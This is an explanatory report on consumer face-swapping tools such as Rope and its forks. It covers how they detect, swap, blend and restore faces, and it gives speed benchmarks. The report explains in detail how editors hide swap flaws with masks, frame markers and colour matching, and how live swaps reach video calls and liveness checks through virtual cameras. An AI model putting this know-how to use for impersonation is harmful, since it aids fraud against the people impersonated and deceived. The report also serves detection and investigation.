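# Consumer face-swapping software and deepfake impersonation: what tools like Rope can do, what they need, and how well their output is detected

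## What face-swapping software is and how it reached ordinary users

Face-swapping software puts one person's face on another person's body in video. The performer keeps their own expression, pose and surroundings. Hobbyists could do this in 2018, but they needed many pictures of both people and hours of computing for each new pair. Since 2023, free programs have needed only one photograph and a home computer. Rope, by a developer known as Hillobar, is one of them.

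### Face swaps and other deepfakes

A face swap is one kind of deepfake. In this report, "deepfake" means video, images or sound that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (Dehghani and Saberi, 2025) describes a narrow sense of the term that covers only forged faces and a broad one that includes entire AI-generated scenes.

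Suppose an actor records a speech at a desk and software gives him a chief executive's face. That is a face swap. The executive's photograph supplies the source face, and the actor's recording is the target video. (Some writers use "target" for the person whose face someone copies, so it pays to check.)

Unlike face-swapping, face reenactment starts with a picture of the impersonated person and takes only the movement from somebody else. DeepFaceLive, a live face-swapping program that its developer published on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes a module that makes a still portrait copy the user's facial movements. Lip-syncing software redraws only the mouth in genuine footage, such as an interview, to match a new soundtrack. Fully generated video uses no source footage. The software produces the entire clip from a typed description, such as one of a politician at a rally.

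Telling these apart helps in judging a suspect video, because they go wrong in different places. A face swap keeps the performer's build, neck, hands and hair. *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub* (Biometric Update, 2024) found demonstrations of a program called Deep-Live-Cam remarkably convincing, apart from some trouble with neck size. The voice is also the performer's, unless the impersonator adds separate voice-conversion software or can imitate the accent.

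### Models, graphics cards and cameras

The new face comes from a model, a piece of software whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, a computer repeatedly runs example faces through it, measures how far each result is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts the weights. Training is slow, but it produces an ordinary file, and anyone with a copy can use the model without repeating the process. Much of the change since 2018 has been in whether users train a model themselves or use one that somebody else has already trained.

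Most users run these models on a GPU, the graphics processor that gamers buy, which does many small calculations at once. A GPU has its own memory, called VRAM, which must hold both the models and the frames being processed. An ordinary processor can do the same work, but much more slowly.

A pre-rendered swap is made in advance and played back later, so its maker can leave the computer running overnight, repair bad frames and throw away failures. A real-time swap happens during a live call. At 25 frames a second, the software must deliver a new frame every 40 milliseconds, and the other person sees any mistake as it happens. To get the picture into the call, the user needs a virtual camera, software that presents a video stream to other programs as if it came from a webcam.

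The same route can be used against liveness checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera during remote identity verification, such as when a bank opens an account online. A check may ask the applicant to turn their head. Alexey Khitrov, president of the detection company ID R&D, argued in a Biometric Update webinar that biometrics are "very exposed" unless the checker can also detect video injected into the feed. His company sells such detection, so he has an interest in the claim, but the logic holds because testing the face in the picture does not establish where the picture came from.

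### From training runs to a single photograph

Dehghani and Saberi date the first deepfakes to 2017. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFaceLab*, date DeepFakes, the early program that gave the genre its name, to 2018. It offered a complete process for replacing one face with another, but they thought its results were poor. Their own program, DeepFaceLab, came out in June 2018 as open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code.

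A DeepFaceLab user started with two videos, one of each person. The software found and cropped the faces in both, trained a model on them, then fitted the new face into the footage and blended the edges. This was already much less work than older methods of cutting and pasting parts of images, which took considerable expertise and often left visible flaws. DeepFaceLab aligned the faces automatically and did not need the two people to make matching expressions.

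Users still had to collect footage and wait for a model to train. Petrov and colleagues describe their method as one-to-one, meaning each model works only for the two people whose faces it was trained on, and a new pair requires new footage and another training run. Larger collections generally gave better results, but noisy material made them worse, so users also had to clean what they gathered. In one comparison, the developers limited training to about three hours on a single gaming GPU. They used a deliberately light model whose output was 96 pixels wide, so three hours is closer to a minimum than to the time a polished video took.

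Face-swapping also took skill. In *DeepFaceLab*, the lead developer, iperov, told users that there was no "make everything ok" button, that they should spend time studying the workflow, and that experience with professional video-editing programs was desirable. The YouTube channels he listed as users have names such as deeptomcruise and arnoldschwarzneggar. Celebrities were the obvious subjects, probably because the method needs plenty of footage and they have been filmed a great deal, as well as because audiences like them. A private person with a few photographs online was a much harder subject.

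DeepFaceLive, which iperov began in December 2020, brought face-swapping to streaming and video calls. Users could skip training by choosing one of its ready-made faces or supplying a single photo. For higher quality or a closer match, iperov still recommended training a model in DeepFaceLab.

The larger change is that a face swap can be made from a single photo of the source face. A one-photo model needs no training on that person because its makers have already trained it on many other people. SimSwap was an early example, and an older DeepFaceLab page on GitHub pointed to it as a way of swapping with "ONE single photo". The most widely used model in the programs described here is inswapper_128, from the face-analysis project InsightFace. Biometric Update reports that it was trained on millions of pictures of thousands of people, under varied lighting and from varied angles. It outputs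 a face only 128 pixels wide, so many programs add a second model to sharpen the result. Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, a survey that compared many methods, reports that InsightFace preserved identity best in every evaluation, while SimSwap was better at keeping pose and expression.

Roop put a one-photo model into a simple package in May 2023. Its developer wrote on GitHub, "You only need one image of the desired face. No dataset, no training." Users no longer had to collect data or spend time training a model, so private people lost the practical protection those requirements had given them.

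Two obstacles remained. The developer warned that installing Roop required technical skills and was not for beginners. And although an early version opened a small window, the later instructions were to start Roop from the command line by typing the program's name followed by a string of options.

Roop was not maintained for long. In a notice preserved in a copy of *Roop* on GitHub, the developer explained that a colleague with access to the code had put a "problematic video" into the documentation during July and August 2023, where it went unnoticed for two weeks. The developer called this a complete breach of trust and gave up overseeing software with such ethical issues. But the code stayed public, and other people were already building on it. By May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted about 6,700 copies, or forks, of Roop on GitHub. Anyone can develop a fork separately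 without asking the original author.

### Rope and its successors

Rope uses the same technique and swapping model as Roop, inswapper_128, but is built around a graphical user interface (GUI), with windows, buttons and sliders in place of typed commands. The one-line description on a December 2023 copy, Chris-R-R's *Rope*, is "GUI-focused roop".

In August 2023 Hillobar advertised an "Ugly GUI, but incredible features and fast workflow" in the release notes for *Rope*. The release had a video player that showed the swap as it ran, and users could change settings while they watched. They could see at once whether a hand across the face spoiled the effect, instead of typing options, waiting for a finished file and starting again. Everyday use no longer required the command line, but set-up still involved typed commands and an Nvidia GPU.

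Hillobar named the later versions Crystal, Sapphire, Ruby, Opal and Pearl. Ruby, released in December 2023, ran nearly twice as fast as its predecessor by the developer's own timing. It let users mark frames to apply different settings to different parts of a video, and it offered several kinds of mask to protect hair or objects from the swap. Pearl, released in May 2024, let users choose an output resolution of 128, 256 or 512 pixels. The "real-time player" in these versions shows a preview to someone editing a recording and does not swap faces during a live call.

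Rope itself has not been developed further since then. The latest update listed in Hillobar's *Rope* is dated 27 May 2024, and a November 2025 list of releases had nothing newer than Pearl. Hillobar always presented Rope as a personal project, and said early on that there was no time for troubleshooting or adding requested features.

By September 2024, other developers had continued Rope as a community version called Rope-Next, whose changelog survives in a copy, nyxira2012's *Rope*. Its contributors added webcam and virtual-camera features from another fork, Rope-Live, which let users swap faces in live calls. They also added an editor for changing a face's expression and pose, and support for models trained in DeepFaceLab. Users could then get the older method's closer match to one person in a newer, easier program.

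One of the main contributors, argenspin, then built VisoMaster with a developer called Alucard24. It is effectively Rope's successor, with overlapping developers and features. It swaps faces in recordings or through a virtual camera, and its automatic installer for Windows computers with Nvidia cards removes much of the installation difficulty that remained in Roop and Rope. A community version, VisoMaster Fusion, appeared in November 2025, and its maintainers credit both original developers. By mid-June 2026 it had reached version 3.6.1, with new tools for restoring expressions and handling objects in front of the face. Rope itself, as of late 2026, has not changed for two and a half years.

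FaceFusion and Deep-Live-Cam are separate programs that can use the same model as Rope. A 2024 version of FaceFusion on GitHub listed inswapper_128 and SimSwap among several swapping models, and FaceFusion added support for DeepFaceLive's models that December. It is still in development, with version 3.9.0 released on 3 September 2026, according to Magic Hour's *How to use FaceFusion* (2026), a guide by a company that sells a competing service.

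Deep-Live-Cam focuses on swapping faces in live video. Biometric Update reported that Ars Technica had described it as an earlier fork of Roop. It also uses inswapper, with a second model to clean up the face. In August 2024 it briefly topped GitHub's list of trending projects. Its developers were still changing the code on 8 November 2026, and on 17 November it had 98,186 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms, while Roop had roughly 30,000 in May 2025. Stars are bookmarks, so they show interest among people who browse GitHub but don't measure how many people use the software, let alone how many use it for impersonation. The DeepFaceLab and DeepFaceLive repositories are archived, so people can still copy the code, but nobody updates it.

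Many of these programs share one swapping model, inswapper_128, so an investigator learns less from a program's name than they might expect. Rope, Roop and Deep-Live-Cam differ in their controls, masks and handling of live video, but all three can use this model to generate the same 128-pixel face. Findings about inswapper_128 are therefore relevant to Rope even if the researchers did not test Rope itself, as long as the later processing was similar.

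### Local programs, hosted sites and paid services

The programs in that lineage are all free, and users download the code and the weights and run them on their own machines. Nobody else sees the source photograph or the finished video, and no company can refuse the job. Developers can build in limits, as Roop's did with measures against nudity, but because the code is open, other people can remove them. One fork from June 2023, roop-unleashed, was advertised with the word "Uncensored", according to its entry on Ecosyste.ms.

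Hosted websites and phone apps run the face swap on a company's servers, so the user needs no GPU and installs little or nothing. Reface, a phone app, lets people put their own face into trending clips and film stills from its collection, and other services accept uploaded photos and video. The operator holds the files, at least for a while, and can block a request or close an account. Many of these sites charge for longer videos, usually through credits or a subscription.

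Customers of paid services buy skill or support as well as computing. Legitimate businesses pay for live swapping or for an API that lets their own software order swaps in bulk; Magic Hour's *Swapface review* lists AKOOL as offering both. Other sellers provide scammers with ready-made face-swapping tools and help in using them. These buyers may have no technical ability, so the difficulty of installing a free program is a poor guide to who can obtain a convincing swap.

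Some products fit more than one of these categories. FaceFusion is free, but its makers sell Windows and macOS installers for a one-time payment to people who want to avoid the set-up, according to Product Hunt's *FaceFusion* listing. RunDiffusion offers the same program on its own servers, according to *FaceFusion 3.0 Overview* (2024). A FaceFusion video may come from a private computer, with no record kept elsewhere, or from a company that has the customer's payment details.

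## How the software swaps a face and corrects it frame by frame

Rope works through a video one frame at a time. In each frame, it finds the face, cuts it out, turns it upright, runs a model that draws the new face, and pastes the result back. The user can then correct what went wrong. Most of the flaws a viewer might notice come from one particular step, so it helps to follow a single frame through the process. Suppose an actor's face fills a square 512 pixels across in this frame and his head tilts by 10 degrees.

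### Finding the face and turning it upright

A face detector, a model trained to locate faces, first finds the actor's face and a few landmarks on it. Swapping needs five landmarks: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Rope-Next, the community continuation of Rope, also has detectors that mark up to 478 points, but manual corrections still use the basic five, according to the changelog in a later copy of Hillobar's program.

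The program then aligns the face by calculating one rotation, one change of scale and one shift that together bring the five landmarks as close as possible to fixed positions in a standard square. For the actor, it rotates the picture by 10 degrees and shrinks it to a quarter of its width, which gives a crop 128 pixels across with the eyes level. The program records these operations so that it can reverse them later. Because every crop has the face in the same place at the same size, the swapping model is much easier to train.

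Alignment can level a tilted head, but it can't turn a sideways head to face the camera. In full profile, one eye and one corner of the mouth are hidden, so the detector can only estimate where they are, and an error there shifts or skews the whole new face. The swapping model adds its own errors. *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev et al., 2026) reports that SimSwap and similar models produce local flaws when the pose changes a lot or something covers the face.

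### From a photograph to an identity embedding

The software detects and aligns the face in the source photograph in the same way, then runs it through a face-recognition network. The network outputs an identity embedding, a list of numbers that represents whose face it is. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes the design behind many of these networks. The network in that paper takes a crop 112 pixels square and outputs 512 numbers.

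ArcFace trained its network to sort photographs by person, using up to 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people. The network's output for each picture, called an embedding, can be thought of as an arrow, and each person in the training set has a reference arrow. The network has to output an arrow that points closer to the right person's reference than to anyone else's. ArcFace makes this harder by adding 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between the picture's arrow and the correct reference. A picture 30 degrees away then counts as almost 59 degrees away, so the network has to group pictures of the same person more tightly to reduce its error.

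To compare two faces, software takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity can be shown with lists of two numbers instead of 512, such as a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 12 + 12 = 24. Drawn as arrows, a and b each have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The score is 1 for arrows pointing the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

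The gap is less clear-cut for real faces. In one of Deng and colleagues' tests, on a standard collection of 13,233 photographs, a photograph's embedding was on average 28 degrees from the average embedding of the person in it (a cosine of about 0.88). That person's average was 67 degrees from the nearest other person's (about 0.40). Two photographs of the same person would usually score lower than 0.88, because each differs from the average in its own way. If those differences were unrelated, the score would be a little under 0.8. Differences in age and pose lower it further.

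Extra photographs help even when the model needs only one. Rope can merge several source pictures by taking the mean or median of their embeddings, which makes the result less affected by an odd expression or bad light in any one picture. Deng and colleagues did the same when they had several pictures or a video of someone.

An embedding leaves out most of the photograph. The network reduces the 37,632 values in a colour crop 112 pixels square to 512. Training also pushes it to discard whatever differs between pictures of the same person, such as lighting, expression and make-up. The embedding preserves general facial proportions well but may lose a small scar or a mole. A swapping model that receives only the embedding cannot recover these lost details.

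### Drawing the new face

The model inswapper_128 takes the aligned crop of the actor, 128 pixels square, and the 512-number embedding of the source face, and outputs another crop of the same size. InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* presents the small size as a compromise between quality and the computation required. InsightFace hasn't documented how it trained the model, so the clearest guide to how this kind of model works is SimSwap, whose design is published.

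SimSwap turns the target crop into features, which are grids of numbers that represent edges, shapes and shading. It then changes those features using the source embedding and turns them back into a picture. *NullSwap* (2025) calls SimSwap a milestone and says later models used the same pipeline with additions.

The change in the middle uses adaptive instance normalisation. For each grid of features, the model subtracts the average and divides by the spread, then multiplies by a new spread and adds a new average, both calculated from the identity embedding. For example, a grid with just two values, 3 and 5, has an average of 4 and a spread of 1, so the values become −1 and 1. If the new spread is 2 and the new average is 10, they then become 8 and 12. The second value is still higher than the first, so the layout of the actor's face survives, but the levels now depend on the source face.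 SimSwap repeats this over many grids and several layers.

Nobody has a photograph of the correct result, because one person's face never really appears on another person's head. Developers therefore train these models with several partial measures of success, called losses, which training tries to make as small as possible. The identity loss runs the swapped face through a recognition network and compares it with the source:

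identity loss = 1 − cos(swapped face, source face)

For the two embeddings in the example above, the loss would be 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. A result with a cosine of 0.40, about the level of two similar-looking strangers in the ArcFace test, would have a loss of 0.60.

On its own, this measure would favor a picture that scores well on a recognition network but looks terrible to a person. *Facke* (2022), a survey that includes a rebuilt SimSwap, lists the other measures. An adversarial loss comes from a second network trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. A reconstruction loss applies when the source and target show the same person, since the correct output is then the target itself. SimSwap also compares the internal features of the result with those of the target, but only in the later layers of the second network. This keeps the pose and expression without forcing the model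 to copy the actor's skin texture, which would bring back some of his identity.

These aims conflict. A model that returned the actor's face untouched would keep his expression perfectly but fail at the swap. Shchekotov and colleagues tested the opposite extreme by training a version of their model with only the identity and adversarial losses. Identity similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but head pose error rose from 1.61 to 4.62 and expression error from 0.67 to 1.17. *MotionSwap* (2025), another reworking of SimSwap, changes the weight of each loss during training to try to balance them.

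inswapper_128 favours identity, while SimSwap is better at keeping the pose. In *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues put numbers on the difference by testing 14 models on 10,000 pairs of videos. InsightFace's model scored 0.73 for identity similarity under ordinary conditions and 0.67 when pose, lighting or expression varied, against 0.61 and 0.55 for SimSwap. Its pose error under ordinary conditions was 2.84, against SimSwap's 2.14.

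That identity score may partly reflect how researchers measure it. Shchekotov and colleagues found that a model scores higher when they measure it with the network it was trained against. REFace dropped from 0.64 to 0.39 when they used a network it had not been trained against. InSwapper, their name for InsightFace's model, scored 0.60 with the network that supplies its embeddings and 0.56 with another, so its advantage seems mostly real. Even so, these scores only measure resemblance according to a recognition network, and people who know the person may look at other things.

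### Pasting the face back

The program now has a new face 128 pixels across, upright, in a square crop. It reverses the alignment, which means enlarging the crop four times and tilting it back by 10 degrees so that it covers the actor's face. Pasting the entire square would leave an obvious edge, so the program blends the two pictures with a mask. For every pixel, the mask M has a value between 0 and 1:

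output = M · swap + (1 − M) · original

Suppose a pixel near the jaw has a brightness of 160 in the swap and 120 in the original. If the mask value M is 0.75, the output is 0.75 × 160 + 0.25 × 120 = 150. With the same two brightnesses, a pixel in the middle of the cheek, where M is 1, comes out at 160, and one on the neck, where M is 0, stays at the original 120. Reddy and Das (2026), in *RLDF*, used the same formula to build a collection of partial swaps in which only the eyes, nose, mouth or eyebrows changed. They blurred the mask edges so that each region faded into its surroundings.

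If the fade is too narrow, a line appears where the colours differ, often along the forehead or jaw, and if it is too wide, features of both people show at once, such as a faint second eyebrow. Hillobar changed the default border in December 2023 to get rid of some "blending lines", so ordinary users had evidently been seeing them. Li and colleagues also observed seams in several models, mostly when lighting, pose or skin tone differed between source and target.

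The swap also keeps the actor's head because of the mask. M falls to 0 before it reaches the hair and ears, and the outline of the jaw usually stays close to the original. If the actor has a broad face, a person with a narrow face will appear to have a broad one. According to Li and colleagues, SimSwap and similar models improve the inner face but often get the face shape wrong. Someone who knows the real person well might notice the wrong shape before any technical flaw.

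### Why the result looks soft, and what a restorer adds

The model outputs an image of 128 × 128 pixels (16,384 in total), but the actor's face takes up 512 × 512 pixels in the frame (262,144), so each generated pixel has to cover 16 pixels of the frame. Ordinary enlargement fills the gaps with in-between values, which makes smooth transitions but adds no detail. An eyelash one pixel wide in the original footage would be a quarter of a pixel wide in the crop, so it disappears.

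The softness is more noticeable when the face is larger in the picture. A face about 128 pixels across, as in a small window on a group call, doesn't need to be enlarged, so little softness shows. In a close-up, the cheeks look smooth and slightly out of focus next to a sharp collar or hair. This might be why InsightFace's model did worse on realism than on identity in Li and colleagues' tests. Under ordinary conditions, seven of the other 13 models scored better on FID, a measure of how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones.

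A face restorer is a second model that sharpens and redraws the swapped face. Rope offers several, including GFPGAN and CodeFormer, which researchers developed to repair old or damaged photographs. Both were trained to reconstruct sharp pictures from deliberately degraded copies. GFPGAN draws on a network that can already generate detailed faces, while CodeFormer assembles its result from a learned dictionary of small pieces of face. Both add eyelashes, clear irises, separate teeth and skin texture, which can improve the swapped face dramatically.

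But the restorer invents this detail. Many different sharp faces would look identical when shrunk to 128 pixels, and nothing in the small picture shows which of them is correct. The restorer outputs a face that is likely given the faces it was trained on. It usually receives only the swapped face, not the source photograph, so it can't match wrinkles or teeth to the real person's. Restored faces tend to have even skin and regular teeth, and sometimes look a bit younger or more generic. An investigator therefore shouldn't use the shape of a tooth or the pattern of an iris in a suspect video to identify anyone.

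Restorers are also useful in programs that aren't built on inswapper_128. *Face Swap via Diffusion Model* (Wang, 2024) uses CodeFormer in the blending step of a quite different swapper to improve the picture. Signs of restoration therefore don't show which model swapped the face.

Rope can also produce a swapped face 256 or 512 pixels across from the same 128-pixel model. For a 512-pixel face, it takes every fourth pixel in each direction from 16 different starting positions. This gives 16 small pictures, each showing the whole face with a different set of pixels. The program runs the model on each picture and interleaves the pixels of the outputs to form the full-size face. A 256-pixel face needs four runs. Hillobar's own timings rise steeply with face size, as one would expect from the repeated runs.

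This method keeps more of the fine shading in the footage and makes edges look cleaner. It gives the model no more information about the source face, because every run uses the same 512 numbers. The outputs can also differ slightly from each other, which may leave a faint, regular texture across the skin. Rope-Next users can also choose other swapping models, according to its changelog, including an unofficial version of SimSwap made for 512 pixels.

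### Why separate frames flicker

Rope calculates the source embedding once and uses it for the entire video, so the identity input stays the same throughout. Everything that depends on the footage changes between frames, including the landmarks. The detector locates them again in every frame, and its estimates shift slightly even when the actor sits still.

A swapped video can shimmer even when each frame could pass as a photograph. If the crop shifts by half a pixel, the new face shifts by two pixels after the program enlarges it four times. If the crop then shifts equally far the other way in the next frame, the face jumps by four pixels relative to the head, which looks like trembling at 25 frames a second. The mask can also move, which shifts the edge of the swap along the jaw. Restorers make the problem worse because a tiny change in the input may produce different eyelashes or skin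 texture.

In 2023, Hillobar partly addressed this problem by using a faster detector that was more stable over time when restoring faces in video. Still images used a different detector. A steadier detector reduces the trembling caused by landmarks, but the swapping model and the restorer still don't use their output from the previous frame.

Li and colleagues tested stability on 100-frame segments from 30 videos. They compared general image features in each frame with those in the first frame and the previous frame. InsightFace's model was the most consistent in full 4K frames, but an older model, FaceShifter, did better on small crops of the face. The crops are probably more relevant, because most of a full frame is untouched background. Neither comparison is well suited to catching a shimmer in the eyelashes, because it barely changes these general features.

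### Frame markers

Rope's editing functions change how the program carries out the steps above, but do not let users paint on a face. A frame marker stores a set of parameters at a chosen frame, and the program applies them from that frame until the next marker.

Markers let the editor change settings partway through a video, which is useful because the best settings for one part can spoil another. A mask that protects a hand as it passes the actor's mouth may also remove part of the swap once the hand has gone. With markers, the editor can apply the mask only for the two seconds when the hand is in the way. The editor can also increase the sharpening for a close-up and reduce it when the camera moves back. These adjustments hide brief failures that would otherwise reveal the swap, which is one reason a pre-rendered swap can look much better than a real-time one.

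A marker can only apply functions that the program already has. If none of the available masks separates the hand properly, switching masks at the right moment does not help. Because a marker changes the parameters from one frame to the next, the skin might also suddenly sharpen, or the edge of the face might move, for no reason visible in the scene. In 2023, Hillobar listed a related bug in which frames before the first marker took whatever parameters the user had set last. An editor who overlooked this could leave the opening of a video with the wrong parameters.

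Kesavarajah, Tahiri and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Technology Unveiled*, used Rope in this way to make a mock scam video of their project leader, Claudiu Popa. They generated the footage with Runway, a commercial video generator that also handled most of the lip-syncing, then put Popa's face on it with Rope. They did most of the cosmetic work in Rope, editing specific frames and making many small corrections so that the video would look more realistic to an untrained viewer. They also praised one of Rope's face detectors as an editing tool, which makes sense if better face placement removed some of the flaws. Their account is good evidence that people use these functions for impersonation, but they published no comparison of the video before and after editing, so it doesn't show how much difference the functions make.

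### Masks for mouths, eyes and objects

An occlusion mask marks the pixels where a hand or object covers the face, so that the swap leaves them unchanged. In the blending formula, M is 0 at those pixels. Without the mask, the model draws a face over the hand, and the fingers blur into the cheek or vanish.

One model in Rope automatically detects anything in front of the face. Another marks the area that matches a typed word such as "microphone". A face parser, which labels each part of the face, can keep regions such as the mouth or neck out of the swap. Users can view the mask to see what it covers.

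The mask usually fails at the edge of an object covering the face. Suppose a fingertip has a brightness of 200 and the swapped cheek underneath it has 140. With M at 0, the output is correctly 200. If the mask is uncertain and M is 0.5, the output is 170, and the finger looks half transparent. This often happens with fast movement, loose hair and the rims of glasses, because the real boundary is blurred or very thin. If the mask instead treats some of the surrounding skin as part of the object, a strip of the actor's own skin remains around it. If the mask misses a gap, such as the space between two fingers, the new face doesn't show through.

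Mouths need a different correction. A 128-pixel model has only a few pixels for the teeth and tongue, and Li and colleagues found that many failures occurred around the mouth when pose, expression or lighting changed. Rope-Next can restore the actor's own mouth by lowering M over it, using a mask whose shape and size the user can adjust. The teeth and lip movements are then real and match the actor's speech, but the lips may be the wrong shape for the person being impersonated, and there may be a ring around them where the colour or stubble changes.

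The same function can restore the actor's eyes. This brings back his gaze, which the swap can shift slightly so that he seems to look past the camera. It also brings back the colour and shape of his eyes, which matter a great deal in recognising someone. Restoring both the eyes and the mouth hides the two most noticeable kinds of flaw, but leaves less of the impersonated person in the picture.

Rope's differential mask compares the swap with the original and keeps some of the original where the two are similar. This restores real skin texture and makes the face look less smooth. It also restores the actor's pores and blemishes, so the mask is a poor choice if those are distinctive.

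### Colour matching and landmark correction

A swapped face often has a slightly different colour from the neck below it. Li and colleagues saw this most clearly when the source and target had different skin tones, although InsightFace's model handled those cases better than most. Rope has had manual colour correction since 2023. Rope-Next has more controls and can automatically adjust the swap's range of colours to resemble that of the original face. If the swapped skin has an average brightness of 180 and the original skin has 165, for example, the simplest correction subtracts 15 from every pixel in the swap.

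Colour matching hides an overall mismatch, but it can't correct the direction of the light. If a lamp on the left should cast a shadow across the right cheek, darkening the entire face does not put the shadow there. Coloured light from a screen or passing cars is harder to match because the right correction keeps changing. Viewers may still see a face lit differently from the neck, or a patch of colour that stops at the edge of the mask. Matching the colours too closely can also give the swapped-in face the actor's complexion.

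Rope-Next lets the user correct a misplaced face by moving the five landmarks before they go to the recognition and swapping models. For example, if the detector has put a mouth corner too low, the new face comes out crooked or slides towards the chin. Other functions resize and move the swapped region, or rotate the frame so that the detector can find a sideways face.

The correction works best when the detector's error stays the same over a run of frames. It is less useful for trembling, where the error changes in every frame, unless someone adjusts each frame individually. It can't fix an extreme profile, because half the face is missing and the model draws profiles badly. The typical trace is a face that drifts slightly relative to the ears as the head turns.

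Rope-Next's face editor can redraw the expression or change the direction of the head. For example, it can open an eye that came out half shut. But the more an edit departs from what the actor did, the more likely the face won't match the speech.

None of these functions changes the actor's hair, build, hands, voice or mannerisms. The swap faithfully copies his movements, including how he nods, pauses and smiles, so even in a technically excellent video, the impersonated colleague can seem to behave like somebody else.

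### How diffusion-based swappers differ

Researchers have been replacing this design with diffusion models, which many image generators also use. During training, the computer adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. The model can then make a new picture by starting from noise and cleaning it up, usually over tens of steps. The results are more realistic than SimSwap's, but so many steps make video slow to produce.

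*DreamID* (Ye, Hua and colleagues, 2025) starts from a diffusion model that others had already condensed to run in only one to four steps. It works at 512 pixels, so a face the size of the actor's needs no enlargement or separate restorer. Each single-step swap took 0.6 seconds on a data-centre GPU, which is still far too slow for a live call.

They also found a way to train the model when there is no correct image to compare its output with. Suppose they have two photographs of Anna and one of Ben. An older swapper puts Ben's face on Anna's second photograph. The new model then receives Anna's first photograph as the source and the altered one as the target, and has to put Anna's face back. Its output can be compared pixel by pixel with Anna's original second photograph, which is the correct answer. The older swapper's mistakes appear only in the input, so the new model can learn to do better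 than the older one.

Ye and colleagues tried both InsightFace's model and FaceDancer as that helper. FaceDancer preserves identity less well but expressions better. It gave better results, with a pose error of 2.20 rather than 2.90 and almost the same identity similarity. The finished model kept expressions better than FaceDancer did.

DreamID also uses more of the source photograph. One part of the model receives an identity embedding, as in SimSwap, but another processes the photograph itself. When Ye and colleagues removed the second part, identity similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In principle, the second part lets the model carry over details that an embedding would lose, such as a mole or a distinctive eyelid. It also creates a new kind of flaw, because the model may paste in the source face with its original expression. The embedding is there partly to limit this.

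In its developers' tests, DreamID beat InsightFace's model on identity, 0.71 to 0.65, and nearly halved the error in expression, from 1.51 to 0.789. In sample pictures the developers chose themselves, it preserves objects in front of the face, strong side lighting and even large profile angles, where the older models mostly fail. The scores in the main comparison match those of the four-step version in the paper's supplement, which took 1.3 seconds. The faster version was slightly worse on realism and pose.

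Shchekotov and colleagues used similar training for ALADDIN, published in October 2026, which starts from a larger image generator and needs only one step. They used 1,000 pairs of photographs to compare it with older models and with APPLE, a recent diffusion swapper that takes 28 steps. Higher scores are better for identity similarity, and lower scores are better for the other three measures.

| Model | Steps | Identity similarity | FID | Pose error | Expression error |
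|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 1 | 0.60 | 8.67 | 2.80 | 1.52 |
| SimSwap | 1 | 0.38 | 5.90 | 1.83 | 0.96 |
| APPLE | 28 | 0.40 | 3.22 | 1.86 | 0.63 |
| ALADDIN, more identity | 1 | 0.48 | 3.86 | 1.70 | 0.67 |
| ALADDIN, more of the target | 1 | 0.40 | 3.13 | 1.45 | 0.56 |

InSwapper still has the highest identity score here, though the choice of scoring network helps it a little. When the other network scores identity, InSwapper's lead over the first version of ALADDIN shrinks to 0.56 against 0.53. The diffusion models are well ahead on realism and expression. Small differences mean little, because these are single training runs and the developers used the same 1,000 pairs to choose which versions to report. The figures also can't be compared with those from other papers. For example, SimSwap's FID is 5.90 here and 19.77 in Ye and colleagues' tests.

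ALADDIN still has trouble with unusual source faces and large age differences, and details such as a tattoo blur in versions that keep less of the target. By late 2026, neither ALADDIN nor DreamID had become a standard part of home face-swapping programs. DreamID's developers at ByteDance had not released its code or weights. ALADDIN's code is public, but its weights are available only to approved researchers. Sumsub, an identity-verification company that wants realistic swaps for testing its own detectors, supported the work on ALADDIN.

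Improving each frame separately does not remove flicker. Shchekotov and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not enforce consistency between frames. Li and colleagues describe several other diffusion models that work on video directly. One of them, HiFiVFS, builds on a video generator and processes frames as a sequence, which makes the face much steadier over time. CanonSwap converts each frame to a standard pose, changes the identity, and then restores the original movement.

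## Memory, hardware and speed in published measurements

How well a graphics card handles face-swapping depends on its VRAM and its speed. Speed matters most for live swaps, which have to keep up with the camera.

### Rope's own benchmark

Hillobar timed successive versions of Rope on one clip of 269 frames at 2048 × 1080 pixels, which lasts just under 11 seconds at 25 frames a second. The computer had an Intel i5-13600K processor and an RTX 3090 Ti with 24 GB of VRAM. The times below are for Pearl, the last version, running five threads, so it processed about five frames at once. Dividing 269 by each time gives the frame rate.

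| Task | Time (seconds) | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Swap at 128 pixels | 4.4 | 61 |
| Swap with automatic occlusion mask | 4.7 | 57 |
| Swap with mouth mask | 5.1 | 53 |
| Swap at 256 pixels | 8.6 | 31 |
| Swap with GFPGAN | 9.3 | 29 |
| Swap with a mask from one typed word | 9.3 | 29 |
| Swap with CodeFormer | 11.3 | 24 |
| Swap at 512 pixels | 28.6 | 9 |

Anything above 25 frames a second could in principle keep up with a live camera. The plain swap runs at more than twice that speed. Adding GFPGAN brings it down to just above the threshold, and adding CodeFormer brings it just below. A 256-pixel face is also fast enough on its own, but probably not with GFPGAN, which would add 4.9 seconds for a total of 13.5 seconds, or about 20 frames a second. At 512 pixels the card reaches little more than a third of the necessary speed.

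Someone making a recording would barely notice these differences. A minute of video has 1,500 frames, which would take about 25 seconds to process at 128 pixels and 2 minutes 40 seconds at 512.

Processing time rises more slowly than the number of model runs. A 256-pixel face needs four runs and takes twice as long as a 128-pixel face, which needs one. A 512-pixel face needs 16 runs and takes 6.5 times as long. If every run takes the same time, the first two timings imply 1.4 seconds per run over the whole clip, plus 3 seconds for everything else, such as reading the video, finding faces and pasting them back. By that estimate, a 512-pixel face would take 25.4 seconds, a bit under the measured 28.6. At 128 pixels, the swapping model seems to account for about a third of the time.

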